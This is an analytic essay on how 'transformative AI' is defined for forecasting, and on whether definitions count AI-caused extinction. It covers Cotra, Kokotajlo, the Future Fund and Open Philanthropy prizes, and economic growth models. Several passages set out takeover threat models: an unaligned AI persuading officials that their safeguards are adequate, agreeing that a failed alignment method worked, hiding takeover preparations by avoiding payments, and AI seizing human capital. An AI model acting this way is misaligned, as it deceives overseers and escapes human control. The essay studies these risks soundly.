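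Other recent writers have not adopted the three levels. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, compares several definitions, including Karnofsky's and the three-level scheme, and settles on Dafoe's because it is broad. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, sorts transformations by subject and focuses mainly on which kind would come first. Its categories include economic, scientific and "existential" changes, and the existential category includes the risk of takeover by misaligned AI.

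The order also affects how much a forecast depends on whether extinction counts as transformative. Forethought describes one path on which AI speeds up the economy and research before superintelligence arrives. AI would then probably be transformative before it could kill everyone, so counting extinction would not change a forecaster's date. On another path, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, much as in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical shift. Extinction might then be the first large change that AI caused, and a forecaster who required some other visible effect would never record that transformative AI had arrived. In Forethought's view, people paid too much attention to this sudden path, partly because it is easier to imagine.

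## Definitions based on economic growth

Ajeya Cotra quantified Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated when transformative AI might arrive. Growth in gross world product (GWP) had risen from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. She defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration if people used it wherever it was profitable. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so it would have to reach 20–30%. She called this a very extreme standard, since most economists thought even 6% growth implausible this century.

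Cotra was interested in danger as well as growth. In a 2021 podcast interview titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she introduced the term by saying that Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk from such AI. Her definition was therefore partly a way of predicting when AI would become dangerous, and most of the argument about it has been over how well it does that.

### Potential growth

The "if" in Cotra's definition means that AI qualifies by its potential. In another interview, Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she described AI systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration. Such AI would count as transformative even if the growth came much later, because companies took years to adopt it or governments restricted it. It would also count if the growth never came because the AI killed everyone first.

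However, the "if" does not cover every AI that could kill everyone. A tool useful only for designing viruses would never multiply growth, however widely people used it. The "if" allows for slow adoption and regulation, but not for high running costs. Suppose a system is a brilliant political strategist but costs a million dollars a day to run. It might be able to seize power, but it would be profitable in so few places that using it in all of them would barely affect growth.

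The definition is also unclear when the AI is unaligned. If people used such a system everywhere, it might kill them, and growth might then stop. On a strict reading, the system would fail the definition because it was too dangerous to use. It makes more sense to consider only what work the system could do, not whether it would cooperate. Cotra probably meant this, since her report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model with the necessary abilities.

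In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) pictured a less capable system than she had before. She had originally imagined AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of developing AI, because such systems would soon help build others that could automate the rest of science. If they made AI research ten times faster, ten years of work would take one. This was the first of several reasons she gave for raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, so part of the increase came from a change in what she was forecasting.

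The virus-design tool does not meet the lower bar either, but AI that automates AI research does. If such AI leads within a year or two to a system that kills everyone, transformative AI will have arrived before the catastrophe, even if economic statistics show nothing unusual.

### Observed growth

Some forecasters count AI as transformative only once the growth has happened. They might date transformative AI to the first year in which the world economy grows by 30%, or the first in which it doubles. An economy growing at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is a fraction such as 0.03. The table converts some growth rates from these debates into doubling times.

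| Annual growth | Time to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 690 years | The world before 1700, on Cotra's figures |
| 1% | 70 years | The world after 1850, on Cotra's figures |
| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the present rate |
| 9% | 8 years | Kokotajlo's example of a noticeable acceleration |
| 19% | 4 years | The first doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff |
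| 30% | 2.6 years | The top of Cotra's range |
| 100% | 1 year | The second doubling in Christiano's definition |

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used doubling times to describe takeoff speed, or how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls this definition arbitrary. He also thinks the term makes it easy to bring in other assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff would give people time to notice the danger.

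Definitions that require a threshold of observed growth exclude extinction more completely than Cotra's does. If everyone dies while growth is at 3%, growth never reaches 30%, even if the AI could have raised it that far. A forecaster who becomes more worried about extinction may therefore have to lower their probability of transformative AI.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI capable of multiplying growth will exist by 2045. That 60% includes a 10% chance that the AI kills everyone before growth changes. The forecaster gives another 5% to a narrower AI system killing everyone first. The probability of transformative AI is then 60% on Cotra's definition, 65% on an inclusive one, and at most 50% if growth has to reach 30%. If the forecaster raises the 10% to 20%, with nothing else changed, the last figure falls to at most 40% and the others stay the same. A forecaster can avoid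 this problem by counting extinction separately, as the Future Fund's prize did.

Observed growth can also pass a threshold for reasons that have little to do with progress. If a war halved world output and the survivors restored it in two and a half years, growth would exceed 30% a year, although output would only have returned to its prewar level.

### How economists define the term

Recent economic work uses several definitions, some with a much lower threshold than Cotra's. The book *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI capable of increasing growth in total factor productivity by three to five times historical averages, according to the You On AI Field Guide. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In a country where it has grown by 1% a year, the threshold would be roughly 3–5%. Like Cotra's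 "if", the word "capable" makes the definition depend on what the AI could do, so AI that killed everyone could qualify.

In the book's introduction, its editors, Agrawal and colleagues, describe Amodei's "country of geniuses" as millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in almost every field of thought and work 10 to 100 times faster. They asked contributors to assume that this technology existed and work out the consequences. As with other definitions based on ability, whether an AI meets this one does not depend on whether it causes human extinction.

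Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine the approaches. As in Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper, the AI has to outperform people at every economically valuable task, and "if implemented" it would fully automate human labor. The economists then quote Karnofsky's definition as though it were equivalent, but an AI-designed virus that killed everyone might satisfy Karnofsky's wording without making machines better than people at any job.

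None of these definitions requires people to benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' research agenda lists human well-being and decision-making power as separate challenges from economic growth, which suggests they do not expect growth to ensure either. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their view that the greatest risks and opportunities of the coming decade both lie in the widening gap between what AI can do and what institutions can keep up with. The publisher's description of Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* likewise mentions faster scientific discovery alongside lost jobs and more concentrated power.

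Some contributors to the book also give reasons a large change might not show up in growth figures, even if it harmed nobody. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP misses much of what AI provides, including free digital services and quality improvements. Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit how fast even unlimited intelligence could speed up innovation.

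### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's case against growth definitions starts from the purpose of a forecast, which is to help people worried about AI know how long they have to reduce the danger. That time runs out at the point of no return. Kokotajlo thought this point would probably come before an unaligned AI system began building swarms of tiny robots, perhaps when developers deployed the system or finished training it, or even years before that. He expected people to lose influence gradually, not in a single day.

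Kokotajlo then compared the timing of this loss with the timing of growth. AI would need certain abilities before it could speed up the economy, and growth would respond after a delay. A point of no return would also require certain abilities and come after a delay, but the abilities might be different and the delay might be shorter. If so, there is little reason to expect the two to arrive together, and he thought the burden of proof was on anyone who expected them to.

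In some of his scenarios, AI could already multiply growth but has not yet done so. Building factories and robots takes years, and a war or political takeover can be quicker. He noted that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves. The version titled *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* adds a suggestion from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that regulation might hold AI back until it was powerful enough to get around the rules. A forecaster watching economic statistics would miss the danger in all these cases. Cotra's definition handles them well because it does not depend on whether anyone has used the AI.

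Her definition works less well in his other scenarios, in which AI becomes dangerous before it can multiply growth. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to run an economy. AI might also help many people build weapons of mass destruction. Kokotajlo pointed out that an unaligned system would at first only need to neutralize its opposition, at the time a small group of researchers, rather than conquer anyone. If the method meant to make the system safe had failed, the system could simply agree with the respected people already saying that the method had worked.

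One of his examples shows how growth figures could be falsely reassuring. A government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is poor at recognizing objects but very good at predicting human behavior, and it persuades officials that their safeguards are adequate. By then it is too late to stop the AGI. Because the system is expensive and still faces restrictions, the economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. On Christiano's definition this is a slow takeoff, although people lost control before the takeoff began.

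Kokotajlo also argued that growth would be a poor guide to when the point of no return comes, whether or not the important abilities arrived together. If they did, AI might go from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth would probably pick up shortly after the point of no return. If they did not, growth could pick up before or after that point. He did not claim to be certain, and accepted that growth might speed up years before the point of no return.

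His argument also raises a problem for inclusive definitions. Adding extinction to a growth threshold ensures that AI which causes extinction counts as transformative, but people might have lost their last chance to prevent the extinction years earlier. The definition would then give no useful warning.

### Replies and Kokotajlo's later review

The simplest defense of GWP is that it is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo answered that he prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a more precise definition of the wrong one. That preference is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, but it is less helpful for a forecasting question, which someone eventually has to settle. He agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than GWP. Interest rates are another possible guide.

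A stronger objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so we should expect some extra growth before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that speeding up growth might require automating about 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then AI might also be capable enough to cause a point of no return. This reply shows that the catastrophe could come first, but not that it probably would.

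Christiano still expected growth to come first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that companies would develop AI products much faster than past products. Companies could therefore put each generation of AI to work, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one existed. This bears directly on Kokotajlo's argument, because several of his scenarios depend on a long delay between inventing a technology and using it widely.

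In a 2022 post, Cotra questions the idea of a point of no return. A reader suggested that it would come with the first hugely popular AI product. She disagreed, because people could still do many things after that, including alignment research. She thought one could just as easily place it in the past, by arguing that people should have started work on alignment 20 years earlier. In her view, changing course becomes steadily harder, but drastic options such as shutting down every data center might remain until very late. Growth definitions may give a late warning, but if Cotra is right, the date Kokotajlo wants to forecast is hard to define.

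One reader also questioned Kokotajlo's main historical example, that European powers controlled most of the Americas and the world's oceans by 1700, before world growth had noticeably picked up. In the EA Forum comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the reader argued that growth was already unusual by then. Using population as a rough guide, the reader estimated that growth in the United Kingdom rose from 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while world growth doubled from 0.09% to 0.18%. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because the change first became obvious around then, and that it was already too late by then for the people Europeans had conquered. But he conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than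 world output.

Other comments supported him. On LessWrong, a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who say that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can at first reduce output while businesses reorganize around them. Another reader suggested that an AI system preparing a takeover might avoid payments because they leave a trail, in which case its work would never appear in GDP.

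A third commenter was about 80% confident that language models would not push annual growth above 20% within ten years, and equally confident that AI persuasion would become a serious risk in the same period, for example by influencing major political outcomes. The commenter was not yet convinced that catastrophe would come before rapid growth, but accepted that a forecast of one could not be used as a forecast of the other.

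Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and stood by it, if anything more firmly. He wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth sped up, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where it came first. He also wished that more people who disagreed had replied. On balance, his argument is convincing against waiting for observed growth, because a warning that might come after the danger is of little use. It is weaker against Cotra's definition, which fails only if AI could cause a catastrophe before it could multiply growth. Nobody in the exchange showed how likely that is.

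### Growth that leaves people behind

Growth measures can also fail in the other direction, when output soars but people do not benefit. In their paper on redistribution, Growiec and colleagues model how this could happen. Their model economy needs physical capital, such as robots and computer hardware, and instructions for operating it, which either people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks require people, human work remains scarce and well paid. Once AI can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to human work falls towards zero.

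As workers lose income, the share going to AI software may rise for a time. But software is easy to copy, so hardware becomes the scarce input, and in the long run nearly all income goes to hardware owners. At this stage people could still do well as owners, so the paper favors giving everyone a share of capital or taxing capital to fund a basic income.

The model then allows AI to own things. Leaving out taxes and government payments, people's total income is:

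human income = wages + (1 − ζ<sub>K</sub>) × income from capital + (1 − ζ<sub>AI</sub>) × income from AI services

Here ζ<sub>K</sub> is the share of capital that people do not own, and ζ<sub>AI</sub> is the share of AI services that they do not own. Growiec and colleagues first use these terms for foreign ownership. They point out that people's incomes are the same whether the profits go abroad or to an autonomous AI system.

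In a "dual economy", AI systems control their own earnings but respect human property. Managers might give them this control in the hope of higher profits, or the systems might take it. People and AI systems then both build up capital, but the AI economy grows much faster, so the human share of the total shrinks towards zero. Inequality *among people* might even fall, because they would go on working and trading in a relatively stagnant economy of their own.

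A falling share of world income does not have to make people poorer. Suppose that world income starts at 100, all of it going to people, and grows by 30% a year for ten years, reaching about 1,380. If people's share falls to 10%, they receive 138 and are better off than before. If it falls to 5% with the same growth, they receive 69, almost a third less than they started with. Even in the first case, people have lost most of their influence over the economy, and with it much of their ability to defend what they still own.

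The dual economy may not last, because both sides need energy, land and minerals. In the paper's final scenario, AI systems stop respecting human property, take all physical capital and run the world economy as they like. People receive whatever income the AI systems allow, possibly none. The paper calls this kind of takeover an existential risk, then assumes for the rest of its analysis that humanity avoids it. That assumption is reasonable in a study of taxes and basic income, which would no longer matter after a takeover. But the AI in this scenario meets the paper's definition of transformative AI as fully as the AI that makes everyone rich.

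People could also be worse off without any takeover. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that an economy with AGI could produce more goods and higher financial returns while people's health, trust in one another and control over their lives declined. Ruan would keep GDP as a partial signal but judge progress by whether people were able to live well.

If people died out, output might keep growing, as it could in Bostrom's uninhabited future. GDP includes investment as well as consumption, so factories and data centers that AI systems built for their own use could arguably still count. Human extinction would then not qualify as a catastrophe even in a forecasting question that defined catastrophe as a collapse in output.

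## The Future Fund prize that counted extinction automatically

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI. The fund dealt with the limits of growth figures by counting AI that caused human extinction as AGI, whether or not the economy had grown first.

### The contest

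The Future Fund started in February 2022 and made grants worth around $100 million, according to *Future Fund*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum. AI was one of its main priorities, but its staff thought outsiders had not scrutinized the judgments behind that priority enough. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that their concern about AI might turn out to be "a misguided sideshow", or that they might not be worried enough. Either discovery could change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

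They published three propositions with a probability for each, and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved a probability to one of these thresholds:

| Proposition | Probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
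| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The largest prize, $1.5 million, was for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, would check whether the fund had overlooked a deserving entry.

The probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, and not necessarily those of the rest of the team. Beckstead described them as fair betting odds, meaning he would be about equally willing to take either side. A reader pointed out that nobody could collect on a bet that AI would kill everyone. Beckstead replied that he had in mind roughly a bettor watching from outside the world. This avoids the problem with Karnofsky's phrase "widely credited", because an imaginary observer could still judge what happened after everyone had died.

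The 15% also covered outcomes other than extinction. Another reader asked about a future that was great by today's standards but in which AGI had locked humanity into 1% or less of its potential. Beckstead said that this would count towards the 15%. The reader also asked about AGI that faithfully followed someone's values, which gave no weight to animal suffering, and so produced a permanent future with no value or worse. Beckstead said that this would not count, though it would be "a really big deal". The difference was presumably that people had lost control of the AGI only in the first future.

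The contest was supposed to run until December 23, but FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In their resignation statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. Beckstead later added a note to the contest announcement that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, so the definition probably never affected any payouts.

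### What counted as AGI

Beckstead and colleagues asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AI could then staff whole companies, including their management. For the prize, AGI would have arrived if AI systems powered a "comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)".

The fund used the term AGI but defined it mostly by its effects, much as Karnofsky defines transformative AI. The main difference is that the fund's standard of comparison was a fully automated economy instead of the industrial revolution. The 20% and 60% in the table are therefore best read as forecasts of transformative AI.

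The fund clarified that AI would not have to replace people in every job. Karnofsky's "PASTA", a process for automating scientific and technological advancement, would probably qualify, depending on how large its effects were. The fund also said that GWP might stop being a useful guide if events became strange enough, so entrants should consider the "overall level of weirdness" and not rely on any single measure. Its example was AI that caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future potential, which "automatically counts" even though it might not show up as rapid GDP growth.

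Because extinction counts "automatically", nobody has to show that it is as profound a change as automating the economy. The clause also fixes a problem with the first proposition, which applies only if AGI arrives. If the fund had required an economic boom, and an AI system had killed everyone before one began, AGI would never have arrived under its definition. The first proposition would not have applied, and the other two would have been false. If catastrophe can come before growth, as Kokotajlo argued, the fund could have estimated all three probabilities correctly and still missed part of the risk it cared about most.

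The clause's drawback is that it ties the propositions together. Each catastrophe that comes before a boom increases both the chance that AGI arrives and the share of AGI futures that end badly. An entrant who convinced the fund that such catastrophes were likely could have changed two of its probabilities with one argument.

The part about humanity's potential is also much vaguer than the part about extinction. One reader noted that a drastic reduction has to be a reduction from something, and that the fund had not specified what. Another thought people would recognize extinction immediately but might disagree about a dictatorship that merely seemed eternal. The organizers of a forecasting tournament later reused the phrase about a comparably profound transformation in a survey, apparently without the extinction clause, judging by the wording quoted in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell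 us about AI timelines?*

### The virus question

The clause covers AI that *causes* extinction, and readers soon asked what that meant. The day after the announcement, one described a nuclear war in which AGI had gathered some of the intelligence that leaders relied on, or controlled some of the weapons. The reader asked whether this role would be enough to count as causing extinction, even if a similar war would have happened without AGI. The reader also pointed out that almost any earlier event is a cause of a particular war if small differences can change who is on duty that day, and cheerfully threatened to submit an entry that exploited the loophole unless the fund closed it.

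On November 1, a reader named Finn Hambly asked about a harder case, in which someone uses AI to create a synthetic virus they could not have made without it, and the virus kills everyone or drastically curtails humanity's future. Hambly thought this should not count as AGI, because a person and a narrow AI system had caused it. But the clause, read literally, seemed to include it.

Beckstead replied the same day that the point was subtle, that he had not expressed it perfectly, and that he would not count the virus. He would probably count a case in which the AI "somehow formed the intention to do this" and then developed and released the pathogen without human direction, even if the AI could not yet produce as much as a fully automated economy.

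Hambly had specified that the person could not have made the virus without AI. Beckstead was therefore rejecting a common test of causation, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. He wanted the AI to come up with the plan and carry it out without people directing it. The nuclear war would presumably not meet his standard if people chose to fight it, however much they relied on AI.

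Requiring the AI to act on its own initiative is stricter than the fund's test for economic change. If people used AI to automate the world's companies, the resulting boom would count even if they had directed the work from start to finish. The difference makes some sense, because automating an economy takes AI that can do a very wide range of work, so the size of the boom is good evidence of what the AI can do. The number of people a virus kills is only weak evidence of what the AI that helped design it can do. The requirement excludes narrow tools imperfectly, since a system could act on its own and still be good at only a few things.

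Some cases remain unclear. A person might tell an AI agent to kill everyone and leave all the planning and work to it. Beckstead's answer suggests that this would not count because the AI did not come up with the goal, even though the person contributed only one sentence. Or a person might give an AI system a harmless goal, which it pursues in a way that kills everyone as a side effect. No one directed it to do that, but it is debatable whether it intended to cause extinction. Many people who worry about unaligned AI have something like this in mind, and the fund would surely have wanted to include it.

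Under Beckstead's answer, the contest also fails to cover extinction caused by misusing narrow AI. The announcement warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that whoever controlled it could gain too much power and misuse it. Only the first danger appears in the propositions, and one reader said they would enter only if they could write about the second. A virus that a person made with narrow AI would not count as AGI, and the extinction it caused would not count as a loss of control, so the fund would have had to classify that future as one in which AGI never arrived. Convergence Analysis's definition, by contrast, would probably include such a virus.

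The narrower reading is reasonable for a fund mainly worried about losing control of AI, and it avoids counting every disaster that involved a computer. But Beckstead gave it only in a comment, and the announcement kept its original wording. Someone who reads only the announcement will think the definition is broader than he intended.

### One hundred futures

An example with simple numbers shows how much depends on where a definition puts extinction. Imagine 100 equally likely futures:

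- In 30, AI causes an economic boom and humanity survives.
- In 6, AI causes a boom and then kills everyone.
- In 4, AI kills everyone before any boom.
- In 60, neither happens.

In this example, people are better off in the first 30, and the AI acts on its own initiative in all ten extinctions. The growth-based definition used here requires an actual boom. Cotra's definition depends on what AI could do, so some or all of the four early extinctions might count under it.

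| Definition | Chance that transformative AI arrives | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Extinctions classified as "no transformative AI" | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 40% | 25% (10 of 40) | 0 | 10% |
| Growth-based | 36% | 16.7% (6 of 36) | 4 | 10% |
| Beneficial-only | 30% | 0% (0 of 30) | 10 | 10% |

All three rows describe the same futures, and everyone dies in ten of them. But someone who asks how dangerous transformative AI is could be told 25%, 16.7% or zero. The zero is true by definition, so it gives no information about the danger. Switching from the inclusive to the growth-based definition lowers the figure by 8.3 percentage points without any new evidence about AI. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an argument that would lower its estimate from 15% to 7%, a change of 8 points.

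The total stays at 10% because of a basic rule of probability:

P(extinction) = P(T) × P(extinction, given T) + P(no T) × P(extinction, given no T)

T means that transformative AI arrives. Under the inclusive definition, the first part is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the second is zero. Under the growth-based definition, the first part is 0.36 × 0.167 = 0.06. The second is 0.64 × 0.0625 = 0.04, because AI kills everyone in 4 of the 64 futures without a boom. Under the beneficial-only definition, the second part is the whole 10%.

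People often estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that transformative AI arrives by the chance that it causes extinction. This leaves out extinction caused by AI that doesn't count as transformative. The result is right under the inclusive definition, but it is 6% under the growth-based definition and zero under the beneficial-only one. Taking the two numbers from sources that use different definitions causes further errors. Multiplying the growth-based chance of arrival by the inclusive chance of extinction gives 9%, and the reverse combination gives 6.7%, neither of which is anyone's estimate of the risk.

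The omission is most serious when the risk changes. Suppose new evidence raises the number of early extinctions from four to eight and lowers the number of futures in which neither happens from 60 to 56. The total chance of extinction rises from 10% to 14%. Under the inclusive definition, the chance of arrival rises to 44% and the chance of extinction given arrival rises to 31.8%. Under the other two definitions, neither figure changes, so a policymaker who followed only those two figures would not know that the total chance of extinction had risen.

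Beckstead's test for the virus gives a result between those in the inclusive and growth-based rows. If a person misusing a narrow AI tool caused one of the original four early extinctions, that extinction would be classified as "no transformative AI". Transformative AI would then arrive in 39 futures, and everyone would die in nine of them, or 23.1%. The difference is small here, but would be much larger for someone who thought AI-assisted bioterrorism was the most likely way for everyone to die.

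Reporting the excluded extinctions separately avoids these errors, but an existing forecasting question may not ask for that number.

### Open Philanthropy's contest in 2023

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest that it called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. The total prize money was much smaller, at $225,000 for six winners. Essays qualified if they were first published on or after September 23, 2022, the date of the Future Fund's announcement, so people who had started work for the earlier prize could still enter.

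But Open Philanthropy (2023) dropped the extinction clause. It defined AGI as something like AI that "can quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. An essay written for the first contest might therefore have used a definition that counted extinction automatically, then gone to judges whose definition did not mention it.

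Under this definition, whether each early extinction in the example of 100 futures counted would depend on how capable and affordable the AI was. The word "strategically" means that skills such as military planning could matter even if they added little to output. However, a system that was brilliant at strategy but poor at most other work would not qualify, because it had to be able to do nearly all the tasks.

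Entrants in the contest could estimate the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' answers ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first question and from about 5% to 50% for the second. Neither estimate would include an extinction caused by AI that fell short of AGI.

In a footnote, Open Philanthropy wrote that its real interest was "the potential existential threat posed by advanced AI systems", and it invited essays about related ideas such as transformative AI. This largely made up for the missing clause, because an entrant could argue that less capable AI was the greater danger. The judges also scored essays mainly on how much their own beliefs changed, so nobody had to decide whether AGI had arrived. The omission would matter more in a question that someone eventually had to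 settle.

The terminology was still loose when the winners were announced. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said the contest was about when transformative AI would arrive and how much catastrophic risk it posed, although both contest questions had used the term AGI. The contest received 135 entries.

### An estimate of 0.4%

One entry shows how much a demanding definition can lower a forecast. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, based on their reading of the contest's definition. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions. Despite their low forecast, they agreed that AGI might threaten humanity's existence and thought AGI meeting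 the contest's standard was fairly likely by 2100.

They called it "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from lesser kinds, and they took human cost to mean $25 an hour, the figure the Future Fund had used. They also read the definition as requiring AI that people had deployed at scale by 2043. This was stricter than the contest's wording, which referred only to AI that people *could* train to do the work.

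Much advanced AI would fall short of this standard. Their examples include human-level AI that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers but took too much computing power to use widely. Robots that could do most physical work would not count either if they were too expensive to replace low-paid workers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps. They estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the results:

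| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots become widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
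| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first two steps leave a 24% chance. Most of the later drop comes from the requirement that AI be cheap and widespread. Without the steps for running costs, robots, and the production of chips and electricity, the same numbers give about 9%, more than 20 times the published figure. The comparison is rough, because the other probabilities would also change without those requirements. Still, it suggests that two people could agree about the future of AI software and give very different forecasts because only one of them required "AGI" to be affordable.

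Multiplying ten probabilities will nearly always give a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this objection themselves, writing that such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that they had not assumed any one technical approach, and that they had adjusted each estimate for success at the earlier steps. For example, they expected chip factories to be built much faster in a world that already had AGI. This is a fair defence of the estimate, but only for the definition they chose. Many kinds of AI that would matter a great deal could arrive without all ten steps happening.

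Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained why they set aside part of the danger that AI could cause human extinction. They divided existential risks from AGI into two kinds. In the first, a superintelligent system performs a single exceptional task, such as designing a virus or tiny robots to kill everyone. In the second, AI does ordinary tasks on an enormous scale and gradually displaces people. They pointed out that cost and versatility would not matter in the first kind, because the system would need to succeed only once. They concluded that the judges must be worried about the second.

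The observation about cost is good, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Open Philanthropy had written that it was interested in the existential threat from advanced AI, and had not limited this to gradual displacement. If the definition did not fit one of the two main kinds of danger, that suggests it was too narrow for its purpose. Under the Future Fund's rules, an AI system that planned and carried out such an attack on its own would probably have counted, however much it cost to run. If the chance of such an attack by 2043 were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, including it would raise the estimate from 0.4% to about 2.4%.

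Extinction could even lower Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. They expected AGI to increase the risk of engineered pandemics, and treated pandemics as possible derailments, meaning events that might stop transformative AGI from arriving. If AI helped cause a pandemic that killed everyone, the pandemic would count as a derailment under their method.

The judges did not give the essay a prize. Its estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on the state of walking robots and self-driving cars in early 2023, and AI has advanced greatly since then. The 0.4% was their estimate of the probability of cheap, widely used AGI by 2043, and was never an upper limit on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by then.

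## Economic models that treat growth and extinction together

Some economists model rapid growth and human extinction together. Whether they need to distinguish the two depends on their question. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish asked whether investors expect transformative AI, so they could use one definition that covers both outcomes. Economists who ask whether people should build transformative AI have to separate the outcomes, because they are weighing the benefits of growth against the risk of extinction.

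### Why both outcomes should raise interest rates

The argument first appeared in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH*, a post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the idea that market prices already reflect what investors know. The post argued that if investors expected transformative AI in the next few decades, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether they expected aligned AI to make everyone rich or unaligned AI to kill everyone.

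Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's 2023 working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, starts from Karnofsky's definition and divides it into two cases. Aligned transformative AI makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI causes human extinction. The definition covers both outcomes but sets a high bar for each, so it leaves out AI that only doubles growth and AI that kills most people but not everyone.

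To see where the result comes from, suppose someone is deciding whether to spend $100 today or lend it for a year at a real rate of *r*. Several things reduce what the repayment is worth to them:

- *ρ* is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later.
- *δ* is the risk of death during the year. If everyone dies, nobody is left to enjoy the repayment.
- *g* is growth in consumption. People who expect to be richer next year need the money less then than they do now.
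- *θ* is aversion to uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from it.

The lender breaks even when the repayment, after these reductions, is worth as much as the money is today:

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *δ*) = (1 + *ρ*) × (1 + *g*)<sup>*θ*</sup>

When the rates are small, this is close to a simple sum:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θ* × *g*

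At any lower rate, people would rather spend or borrow than lend, and the shortage of savings would push the rate back up. Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in *ρ*, but writing that risk separately makes it easier to see that a rate can be high for two reasons.

| Case | Impatience | Yearly risk of death | *θ* × growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
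| Ordinary economy | 1% | 0% | 1 × 2% | 3% |
| Aligned transformative AI | 1% | 0% | 1 × 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, with a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 1 × 2% | 13% |

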